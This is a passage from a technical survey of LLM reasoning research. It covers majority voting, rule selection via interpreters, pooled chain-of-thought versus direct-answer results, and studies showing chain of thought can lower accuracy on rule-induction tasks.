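The sampling temperature, which Qiu and colleagues suggested as a reason for the flat result without a rule, could have contributed here too, since the vote might have corrected a few slips while sampling introduced about as many. The five answers to each item would show which explanation is right, because five identical wrong answers would indicate a repeated error and five different ones would indicate slips.

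### Accuracy as the number of votes grows

Majority voting over sampled answers, known as self-consistency, raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by almost 18 points in 2022. *More Agents Is All You Need* (Li et al., 2024) reported that performance on a wide range of benchmarks improved with the number of samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still describes the improvement as monotonic, with little further gain after about 40 samples.

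Chen and colleagues found that accuracy can also fall with more votes. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from four datasets and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to check, accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000. For one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer 34% of the time and "not enough evidence" 56% of the time, so a large vote was bound to be wrong. On a set of high-school physics questions, they classed 47% as hard, meaning that GPT-3.5 gave a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one. With more votes, accuracy fell on those questions and rose on the other 53%.

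Chen and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to this mixture of easy and hard questions. The table shows how it can happen in a test set with two possible answers per question, where each sample has a 0.85 chance of being correct on half the questions and a 0.4 chance on the other half. Their simulation uses the same two probabilities, but the figures in the table come from the binomial formula.

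| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 62.2% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15.4% | 57.7% |

Accuracy on the easy questions rises mostly in the first few votes. Answers to the hard questions are split almost evenly between right and wrong, so accuracy on them falls slowly and keeps falling after accuracy on the easy ones levels off. In the limit, the majority vote gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

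If $\alpha$ is the share of easy questions, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of a correct sample on easy and hard questions, going from $K$ votes to $K + 2$ (with $K$ odd) helps only if

$$\alpha(2p_1 - 1)\left[p_1(1-p_1)\right]^{M} > (1-\alpha)(1 - 2p_2)\left[p_2(1-p_2)\right]^{M}, \qquad M = \frac{K+1}{2}.$$

This condition follows from the recurrence in the paper's proof. The theorem as printed reverses the pattern for some mixtures, including the one in the table, for which it predicts a steady rise. The error is in a later step of the proof, which assumes that $p_1(1-p_1)$ is larger than $p_2(1-p_2)$ when it is smaller. The paper's simulations show the correct pattern.

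In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), Bahuguna measured how often voting does harm on GPQA Diamond, a difficult benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. He drew 64 samples per question from two small models without reasoning training.

| Model | One sample | Vote over 64 | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
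| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

The last column overstates the harm because it counts a question even if its accuracy falls only from 2% to zero. Average accuracy still rose slightly for both models. Some losses were large, though, up to 47 points, and a few questions gained as much as 70. Models this weak often give some wrong option a higher probability than the correct one, so majority voting is mathematically expected to lower accuracy on most questions.

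Agreement among the samples poorly predicted which questions voting would harm. Where Qwen's samples agreed most, the vote was right 52.5% of the time, and where Llama's agreed most, it was right only 28.6% of the time. Bahuguna also tried stopping after eight samples if at least six agreed and drawing all 64 otherwise. Accuracy was practically the same with about a third fewer samples, so this rule saved computation but did not identify the questions that voting harms.

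### Voting with reasoning models

A model that reasons well makes fewer mistakes, but it may also make the same mistake more consistently. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Each model answered every question in five benchmarks eight times.

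Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if three of five wrong answers are [4] and two are [2], $C$ is (6 + 2) / 20 = 0.4. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger one. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, but the direction was the same in all nine comparisons that had enough questions the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning.

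Voting should help less when wrong samples agree with each other more often, but reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. That left far fewer questions for a vote to get wrong. On MATH-500, across a wider group of eight models, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models started closer to 100%, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. Weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence never reliably improved on a plain count.

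Loo reports in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three, and 99.6% with fifteen, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one. Loo concludes that such gains rarely justify the extra tokens. However, fifteen samples eliminated four-fifths of the errors, which could justify them where mistakes are serious. The study is small, and it did not test a strict majority vote, because another model chose the most consistent answer from the samples. Loo also reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on a reading test with twenty samples, equivalent to one question in 250.

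Harder problems leave more room for improvement, but voting cannot achieve much of it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from recent mathematics competitions. A majority vote over 16 samples was correct 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have corrected the rest.

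Ma and Zhang then collected eight more responses and replaced the original vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model almost never changed the vote, as expected if the new samples come from the same distribution as the old ones. When the model wrote eight programs and the software ran them, requiring six to agree corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. The gain may come from exact calculation or from approaching the problem differently, since the experiment did not separate the two. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, and these programs had no known answers to check against.

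### Choosing a rule by running it on known examples

In rule induction, the outputs of the seen examples are known, and the software in the 2023 experiment used them to choose among candidate rules. The table uses Qiu and colleagues' results for GPT-4 to compare this method with voting. All figures are raw accuracy, and the rules come from a single round without revision.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
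|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 64.0% | 61.7% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Vote over five direct answers | 65.0% | 61.1% | 65.0% | 31.3% |
| One rule, applied by the interpreter | 78.2% | 77.0% | 51.6% | 5.9% |
| Best of five rules, applied by the interpreter | 79.8% | 86.6% | 62.4% | 12.8% |

Generating five rules instead of one raised accuracy by about ten points on MiniSCAN and List Functions and seven on MiniARC, while four extra samples did not improve direct answers. GPT-4 wrote the five rules at a temperature of 0.7 and the single rule with greedy decoding, so random sampling need not lower the final score if there is a good way to discard bad samples. Even after selection, rules remained less accurate than direct answers on List Functions and MiniARC.

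The difference arises because a vote uses only how often the model produced each answer, while the selection step compares each rule's predictions with what actually happened. The selection step can therefore choose one correct rule over four copies of a wrong one. If each candidate has a 40% chance of being correct and the examples expose every wrong rule, the selection step finds a correct rule among five candidates 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). A vote among five answers, each with the same 40% chance of being correct, succeeds between 32% and 71% of the time, depending on how often the wrong answers match.

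Real examples do not expose every wrong rule. The gain on ACRE was only 1.6 points, probably because its seen examples never have the output "undetermined". Checking more candidates can even lower accuracy, because a wrong rule may fit the examples by accident. On MiniSCAN, with three rounds of revision, accuracy was 98.2% with one candidate per round and 93.3% with five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the larger search overfitted the examples.

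Selection also requires a reliable way to run the rules. Chen and colleagues tested a less demanding substitute, in which the model checks its own answers and discards those it labels wrong before the vote. This check has no known outputs to compare the answers with, and accuracy on AVERITEC still fell as the number of samples grew.

Even when the rule is chosen perfectly, the application gap remains. The seen examples do not include the output for a new input, so they cannot be used to check whether GPT-4 applied the chosen rule to it correctly. In the last two rows of the table, the interpreter applied the rule, so GPT-4 could not misapply it.

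## Pooled comparisons of step-by-step and direct answers

Across many tasks and models, asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly improves accuracy in mathematics and formal logic but helps very little elsewhere. The broadest evidence comes from *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which pooled results from 110 published papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. It also compared ways of carrying out formal plans that models had written. Working through a plan step by step usually beat answering immediately, but often did worse than using a symbolic solver. Models that already reason gain little from being asked to reason step by step, though switching their reasoning on still helps on many tasks.

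### Results from 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues began with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They kept those that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering on the same model and dataset, which left 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper tried several prompts, they took the best score for each method. They left out majority voting and systems with external tools.

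The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those that a program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across these three groups, accuracy was 45.5% without a chain of thought and 56.9% with one. On all other tasks, it was 56.1% without and 56.8% with. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point difference as a success, because a chain of thought takes more computation and a fair test would let direct answering use as much, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

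Several of the large gains outside the three groups came from tasks that require the same kind of reasoning. BIG-Bench Hard, the mixed dataset with the largest gain, consists mostly of algorithmic, arithmetic and logical problems.

Publication bias could inflate all these averages, because researchers who use chain-of-thought prompting have more reason to publish when it works. The new runs are a partial check on this bias, since Sprague and colleagues published full tables of scores, including cases where a chain of thought lowered accuracy.

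### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none was a reasoning model. The table gives average accuracy with zero-shot prompts.

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
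| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions that rest on language and common sense but take more than a simple inference, such as short murder mysteries.

The average gain for the mathematical group is probably an underestimate. One of the group's four datasets is GPQA, a graduate-level science test on which all 14 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with or without reasoning. Such similar scores from models of very different strength suggest a fault in the prompt or the scoring. The average gain on the other three datasets is about 37 points.

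Chain of thought lowered accuracy in 92 of the 377 model-dataset combinations that can be counted in the published table, about a quarter. Excluding GPQA, it did so in 4 of 126 combinations on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 79 of 237 on other tasks. Only about 20 of the 92 losses exceeded five points, and many of the others could be due to chance. The significance tests covered only gains. Outside mathematical and symbolic tasks, 59 of 182 comparisons showed a gain that passed a strict test, and 26 of these gains were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two broad sets of exam questions.

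Some of the symbolic gain reflects poor direct answers more than good reasoning. On the easier deductive problems in ContextHub, a logic dataset with the answers "true", "false" and "neither", Llama 2 7B got 8.3% right when it answered directly and Llama 3.1 8B got 23.3%. Guessing would get about a third right if the three answers are equally common. With a chain of thought, both models reached about 50%, but this may be only because they stopped favouring one wrong label. *WearableQA* (2026), a test on health data from wearable devices, found a similar bias in Llama-3.2-3B, which chose the same letter for 51% of its direct answers to ten-option questions. With a chain of thought, it chose the letters almost evenly.

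Worked examples made step-by-step answers much more accurate on some of the tasks closest to rule application. On the same ContextHub problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 47.3% with a zero-shot chain of thought and 89.3% with three worked examples, while its direct answers rose only from 38.5% to 49.8%. On a task about assigning people to jobs, step-by-step prompting lowered the model's accuracy from 55.2% to 48.8% without an example and raised it from 54.4% to 90.0% with one. Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the zero-shot instruction, so worked examples might have changed their 2023 results. The wording of the instruction mattered much less here than it did for Kojima and colleagues, with four versions giving similar average scores on Llama 3.1 8B.

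### Where the gain on MMLU comes from

MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, which usually indicates a calculation. For GPT-4o, a chain of thought raised the overall score by 4.2 points, and 2.4 of those came from the 10.3% of questions in the equals-sign group. The gain was therefore about 23 points on those questions and about 2 on the others.

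According to the paper's summary, as much as 95% of the gain comes from questions with an equals sign, but this figure is near the top of the range. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B and only 10% for Llama 2 7B, with a median of 62% across the 14 models. On the harder MMLU Pro, where about four in ten questions had an equals sign, the median was 89%. Calculation therefore explains most, but not all, of the benefit for most of these models. The equals sign is also of limited use in deciding when to ask for reasoning, because it may appear only in the model's response.

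Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, found the same division with three models that lack built-in reasoning. He limited most direct answers to 32 tokens to keep the models from writing out steps. A chain of thought raised accuracy by about 60 points on both GSM8K and the MATH competition problems. The average gain was 3.2 points on MMLU, the same as in Sprague's runs, and 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Direct answers became less accurate as problems required more sequential steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought stayed roughly level.

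Kurtulush predicted that reasoning would have no effect or do harm on the two question sets that need little calculation. An earlier version of his study had two scoring errors, but once he extracted the answers correctly, he found no significant harm on either set. Faulty extraction is also one possible explanation for GPT-4's drop on ACRE.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which part benefits from written steps. In one of their examples, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is a short Python program that divides 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40. For logic problems, the plan is a set of formal statements. After writing a plan, the model either answered at once or worked through the plan in text. In a third condition, a solver executed the plan, using Python for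 mathematics and the theorem prover Z3 for logic.

The table gives averages of the separate scores for Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and GPT-4o Mini. All the prompts included worked examples. GSM8K-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. ContextHub's abductive problems require working backwards from an outcome, and FOLIO contains logic problems in more natural English.

| Dataset | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Plan, then immediate answer | Plan, then written steps | Plan, then solver |
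|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.1% | 83.2% | 27.9% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8.1% | 38.2% | 10.4% | 38.1% | 60.1% |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44.1% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| ContextHub, abductive | 44.0% | 50.8% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 69.7% |
| FOLIO | 62.3% | 63.3% | 60.8% | 63.4% | 58.9% |

On GSM8K, a plan added less than two points if the model then had to answer at once, while written steps added about 50. The models could set up the problem but could not do the calculation without writing it out. They calculated about as well as Python with small numbers, but Python was 22 points ahead with large numbers.

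That 22-point difference is close to an application gap, because the model wrote the procedure itself and the conditions differ mainly in what executes it. The comparison by Qiu and colleagues in 2023 was more exact because it held each rule fixed. Sprague and colleagues used different prompts for the solver condition, so the plans may have differed too.

Results on the logic problems are less clear. On ContextHub's abductive problems, writing a plan and then answering immediately did as well as a full chain of thought, mostly because Mistral 7B's score rose from 21.7% to 46.9%. Formal statements can evidently help some models even when the model doesn't work through them step by step.

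The solver beat an ordinary chain of thought in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but in none of the four on FOLIO. A solver carries out the reasoning better than the model does, but only after the model has translated the problem into a form that the solver accepts. Translation was the difficulty on FOLIO, where between 17% and 47% of the formal statements would not run, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses. If a third of the guesses were right, Llama 3.1 70B's solver answered about 77% of problems correctly when it ran. The model's chain of thought scored 72.4% on the whole set, but the problems that the model could translate may have been easier.

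### Models that already reason

Most of these results come from models that would otherwise have answered immediately. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) also gave the instruction to reasoning models. They asked each GPQA Diamond question 25 times under each prompt. Average accuracy rose by about three points for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and fell by about three for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20% to 80% longer. Conventional models generally gained more, but reasoning sometimes led them to miss questions they otherwise answered correctly.

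An instruction to reason can add little when the model will reason anyway, so these small effects do not mean that reasoning itself helps little. Measuring the benefit of reasoning requires turning it off. *ActuBench* (2026) compared six models with and without reasoning on difficult multiple-choice questions for actuaries. Reasoning raised scores by about 3.5 points on average, at about 2.5 times the cost. Much of the average gain came from Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points.

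The advantage for mathematics persists in newer models. In *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on exams for prospective teachers, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-35B's mathematics score by 26.1 points but slightly lowered its scores on some questions about teaching.

But large gains now also appear outside mathematics and formal logic. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026), a study of decisions under company policies, reasoning added 21.8 points in one condition (interval 16.1 to 27.8). *ClickSight* (2026) had models interpret students' learning strategies from records of their clicks, and the thinking versions of Qwen3 did better than the ordinary ones at every size. Models that reasoned could still make errors by overlooking relevant clicks.

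More reasoning does not always improve accuracy, even within one model. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on questions about supplied factual texts rose from 90.75% at low reasoning effort to 94.25% at medium, then fell to 92.67% at high. Fictitious texts gave the same pattern.

Giving both methods the same token budget can also change which one does better, as Sprague and colleagues had suspected. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a prompt that made reasoning models skip their long thinking stage and go straight to a solution. With a similar number of tokens, several short attempts usually included a correct answer more often than several long ones did. This advantage is only useful if there is a way to identify the correct attempt.

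### Limits of the pooled averages

Comparisons between separate models can show an effect that reasoning did not cause. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in 11 models and measured a quality labelled "warm restraint". The average change was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.57. Comparisons of separately trained reasoning and chat models had shown losses of 1.9 to 2.7 on the same measure. Differences in training between the Qwen3 versions may likewise explain part of the gains in *ClickSight*.

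*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that the lowest thinking setting on Gemini 3 Flash still leaves some reasoning on, and that the number of reasoning tokens differs widely between providers. An average over several companies' models therefore combines unequal changes in the amount of reasoning.

An average near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Kurtulush's three models gained 1.2 points on average, but one lost 28.7 points while the others gained 9.1 and 23.2. Sprague and colleagues excluded tasks with images. On such tasks, *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that a chain of thought helps inconsistently and can lower accuracy on perception. Among text tasks, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes.

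Very few of the pooled tasks require a model to work out a general rule and then apply it to new cases. The formal plans come closest, but each plan applies to only one problem. ACRE would count as a symbolic task under Sprague's definition. Symbolic tasks gained 10.9 points on average, but GPT-4 did much worse on ACRE when told to reason step by step. Task type predicts the average effect much better than it predicts the result on any one dataset.

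## Lower accuracy when the rule must be learned from examples

When a model has to work out a rule from examples, written reasoning often makes its answers worse, even on the kinds of symbolic tasks where reasoning helps on average. Three groups of researchers found this in 2024 and 2025, using list and grid puzzles, tasks borrowed from psychology, and games with hidden rules. Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from working out the rule, because the model writes down a simple but wrong rule and then relies on it. On several tasks, better instructions recovered some or all of the loss. None of the three studies tested a model released after May 2025.

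In an early study, *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 51.4% of their list problems but only 11.9% of the grid puzzles from ARC, the larger dataset that MiniARC imitates. They reported that techniques that improve reasoning on other tasks helped little. Low scores alone do not show that reasoning lowers accuracy, because that requires comparing results on the same problems with and without it.

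### Nine datasets with a hidden pattern

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, ran that comparison on 16 models and 8,594 problems from nine datasets. All the problems test in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. The datasets include MiniARC, MiniSCAN and List Functions, which Qiu and colleagues used in 2023, as well as picture-matrix puzzles written as text, translation into artificial languages, and ARC. The examples showed only inputs and outputs, so the models had no worked reasoning to copy.

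The averages below are calculated from the differences the researchers published. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, and tree of thoughts has the model propose several lines of reasoning and choose among them.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 30.1% |
| Chain of thought | 25.0% |
| ReAct | 22.1% |
| Tree of thoughts | 20.4% |

On grids and matrices, models got 42% more problems right when they answered directly than when they used a chain of thought, but on the language tasks they got only 10% more right. Larger models lost less accuracy with a chain of thought and sometimes did equally well with both methods. On two datasets, the advantage of direct answering grew as the number of examples increased from 3 to 15.

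### Distance from the examples

Zheng and colleagues tested several explanations. One is that reasoning puts several hundred tokens between the examples and the answer, which might weaken the examples' influence. To test this, they had six models write filler instead of reasoning before answering. The models recited one, two, four or eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, or counted down from 50, 100, 200 or 400. The filler ran from about 150 to 1,200 tokens, compared with 150 to 500 for an ordinary chain of thought.

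Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer, except when counting down on COGS, one of the language datasets, where models often refused to start from 200 or 400. In a second test, the researchers collected the models' reasoning, moved it to the front of the prompt, before the examples, and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy was substantially higher than with an ordinary chain of thought.

Both results fit the distance explanation, but neither isolates the effect of distance. Reciting a sonnet is a second task, which may itself make a model do worse. Moving the reasoning away from the answer also makes a wrong conclusion easier to ignore, since the examples now come after the reasoning. Distance cannot be the whole explanation. On MiniARC and COGS, models did better after reciting filler than after reasoning about the problem, even when the filler was longer, so something in the content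 of the reasoning must have misled them.

### Finding the pattern and carrying it out

That content could go wrong because the model infers the wrong pattern or because it misapplies the right one. Zheng and colleagues tested the two stages separately on List Functions and MiniSCAN. They first asked six models to state the pattern behind the examples, then gave them the true pattern and asked for the output. The models were consistently worse at finding the pattern than at applying it, though they made mistakes in both.

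The List Functions problems had three examples each, compared with eight in the 2023 experiment. Three examples can fit several rules, so some of the patterns the researchers marked wrong may have been reasonable guesses. This is less of a concern for MiniSCAN, which had 14 examples per problem.

On List Functions, the share of problems on which models succeeded at both stages was close to their accuracy with a chain of thought. On MiniSCAN, however, models succeeded at both stages on 5.32% of problems but answered 16.65% correctly with a chain of thought. So at least two-thirds of those correct answers came on problems where the model failed at least one stage when tested on it separately. Some transcripts show this directly, with a correct answer following a wrong pattern.

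### An explicit and an implicit route

Zheng and colleagues explain these results with two routes to an answer. On the explicit route, the model writes down a pattern and applies it. On the implicit route, it gets from the examples to an output without stating a pattern. Direct answering uses only the implicit route. They argue that chain of thought uses both, but the explicit route often supplies a wrong pattern, and the extra text weakens the implicit route by separating the answer from the examples.

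To estimate how much each route contributes, they sorted the correct chain-of-thought answers. They credited the implicit route when the stated pattern was wrong but the model's direct answer was also right, and the explicit route when the pattern was right but the direct answer was wrong. They credited the implicit route 7.5 times as often as the explicit route on List Functions and 3.6 times as often on MiniSCAN.

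These ratios probably overstate the role of the implicit route, because a wrong rule can give the right output. For example, if the true rule is "keep the first item" and a model states "keep the smallest item", both rules give [2] for the list [2, 9, 4]. The model could follow its wrong rule and still answer correctly, and if it also gets [2] by answering directly, the case counts toward the implicit route. A fairer test would run each wrong rule through a symbolic interpreter and count only the answers that the rule could not have produced.

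On MiniARC in 2023, GPT-4's direct answers were more accurate than the answers produced from its written rules, even when Python applied those rules. This result is better evidence for something like an implicit route.

### Reasoning models on the same problems

Reasoning models can revise a pattern several times before answering, which might correct the errors models make when they state a rule and then apply it. Zheng and colleagues compared three reasoning models with conventional models that answered directly. RAVEN is the set of matrix puzzles.

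| Model | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, direct | 26.7% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| o1-mini | 30.2% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 18.7% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% |

QwQ-32B and o1-mini are small models, so their low averages are little evidence about the effect of trained reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 offers the most useful comparison because DeepSeek trained it from the same base model as V3. The two had almost the same average, although R1 used about 13 times as many tokens by the researchers' weighted count. Trained reasoning therefore brought no overall gain here and no clear harm.

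Parity on MiniARC may not hold for later models, since o3 did far better than GPT-4o on the similar ConceptARC puzzles. However, GPT-4o was not answering directly on those puzzles.

### A simple rule with exceptions

Sometimes a model's reasoning leads it to a rule that is nearly right. Suppose a model has to learn the labels of the ten vehicles listed below, each with its own licence plate.

| Vehicles | Roof | Correct label | Label under "red means A, blue means B" |
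|---|---|---|---|
| Four, each with a different plate | Red | A | A |
| Plate T51 | Red | B | A |
| Four, each with a different plate | Blue | B | B |
| Plate V09 | Blue | A | B |

The model labels all ten, seeing the correct label after each guess, and then goes through the list again. From the second pass on, every correct answer is already in the prompt. When T51 comes up, a model that answers directly can match the plate to the earlier entry and give B. A model that reasons step by step might instead write "The roof is red. Red roofs have nearly always been A, so the label is A." Following the roof rule gets only eight of the ten right on every pass.

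In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test with 240 lists of ten vehicles. They adapted it from an experiment in which people learned more slowly when they had to explain each label. One feature matched the label 80% of the time, three were irrelevant, and one identified the vehicle. The models had up to 15 passes to label every vehicle in a list correctly.

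| Model | Passes needed, direct answers | Passes needed, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

GPT-4o usually got every label right by the second or third pass when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it still got about eight out of ten labels right after 15 passes, which is the accuracy the imperfect rule would give.

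The loss disappeared when the researchers firmly told GPT-4o to match licence plates, so a chain of thought can lead to the right label if the model uses the right feature. Looking for a general rule is a mistake in this task only because the same vehicles keep coming back. For an eleventh vehicle with an unfamiliar plate, matching plates would be useless, while the roof rule would probably be right 80% of the time.

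### Strings from an artificial grammar

Liu and colleagues took six tests from psychology, including the vehicle test, because people do worse on them when they think in words. Another of the six uses a small diagram of points joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from start to finish and writing down the letters gives a valid string. The model sees 15 valid strings and must decide whether a new string follows the same rules.

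An invalid string is a valid one with a single letter changed. If the examples are TXV, TXXV and TPXV, TVXV looks wrong because V never follows T. When the model answers directly, it may use many such regularities at once without having to name them. People can often recognise valid strings in this way without being able to explain their judgements.

The researchers generated 100 grammars and 4,400 test strings, half of them valid, so guessing would get 50% right.

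| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

GPT-4o lost far more accuracy than any other model, partly because it started with the highest accuracy. The two smallest models, which were already close to chance, lost about two points each. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not lose accuracy. GPT-4o's loss hardly changed with the sampling temperature, and simpler grammars still produced losses of 12 to 17 points. On the simplest grammars, both methods scored 100%.

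On a subset of 440 strings, Liu and colleagues also tested o1-preview, the first publicly available version of OpenAI's o1. It scored 57.7%, against 94.0% for GPT-4o's direct answers. The researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so this 36-point difference may partly reflect other differences between the models. But GPT-4o scored only 62.5% on the subset when it reasoned, so reasoning alone could plausibly account for most of the difference. The 2025 conference version of their paper reports no results for reasoning models newer than o1-preview.

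Two other ways of reasoning barely helped GPT-4o on that subset. Accuracy was 64.6% with tree of thoughts and 68.4% with an instruction to look for pairs of letters that occur together, which is a good strategy for these strings. Unlike with the vehicles, most of the accuracy loss remained even when the prompt pointed the model to the right evidence. GPT-4o may not have been able to list and check enough letter pairs in writing, even when told what to look for.

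### Faces that share a description

Some patterns are hard to put into words. In a well-known psychology experiment, people who described a face were later worse at recognizing it. Liu and colleagues built a version with 500 problems that used generated pictures. The model saw one face and had to find the same person among five others. Everyone in a problem had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so a description of those features could not identify the right person.

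All six models scored lower with a chain of thought. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0% to 54.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. The two weakest models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person. The drop for one of these two could easily be due to chance.

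Reasoning could also have made the models lose track of which picture was which. The researchers checked this by asking about one pair of faces at a time, and accuracy still fell. The task was to compare two pictures, not to work out a rule, so the result shows a limit of written descriptions more than a failure of rule induction.

### Tasks where people and models differed

On the other three tasks, reasoning harmed people but did not consistently harm models.

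| Task | Result for people | Result for models |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two statements contradict each other | Worse after explaining how both could be true | GPT-4o rose from about 52% to 94% on two of the three sets of statements; Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by about 5 points on the same sets |
| Choose how full a second glass must be for both to spill at the same tilt | Better when they imagined the movement than when they reasoned in words | No significant change in any of five models |
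| Choose the best of four apartments from many listed features | Worse after deliberating than after a distraction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices; GPT-4o changed little on the harder ones |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on whether models share the human limitation behind the result. Models have read a great deal of formal logic, but the people in the logic experiment had no training in it. Models could also go back to the full list of statements about the apartments, while people had four seconds to read each one. Models presumably lack the physical experience that helps people imagine tilting a glass. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers also changed the tasks to suit the models, and they acknowledge that this could have removed the effect. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest apartment choices fell from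 42% to 6%, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

Human difficulty is thus an uneven guide to where reasoning will do harm, but it is better than picking tasks at random. The researchers drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' published results, and none showed a larger average loss than their own 50. But their 50 results come from only six tasks, so they are less independent than the test assumes.

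### Hidden rules in four games

In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) graded the rules that models stated, whereas researchers scored only the final labels in the vehicle and grammar tasks. They gave eight models records of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack games that mixed familiar rules with hidden special ones. A special rule might let a chess piece move exactly three squares in one direction and then one square down, or let a poker hand with alternating odd and even values beat any straight. The models had to work out the rules from the play but never apply them, so this experiment measures induction alone.

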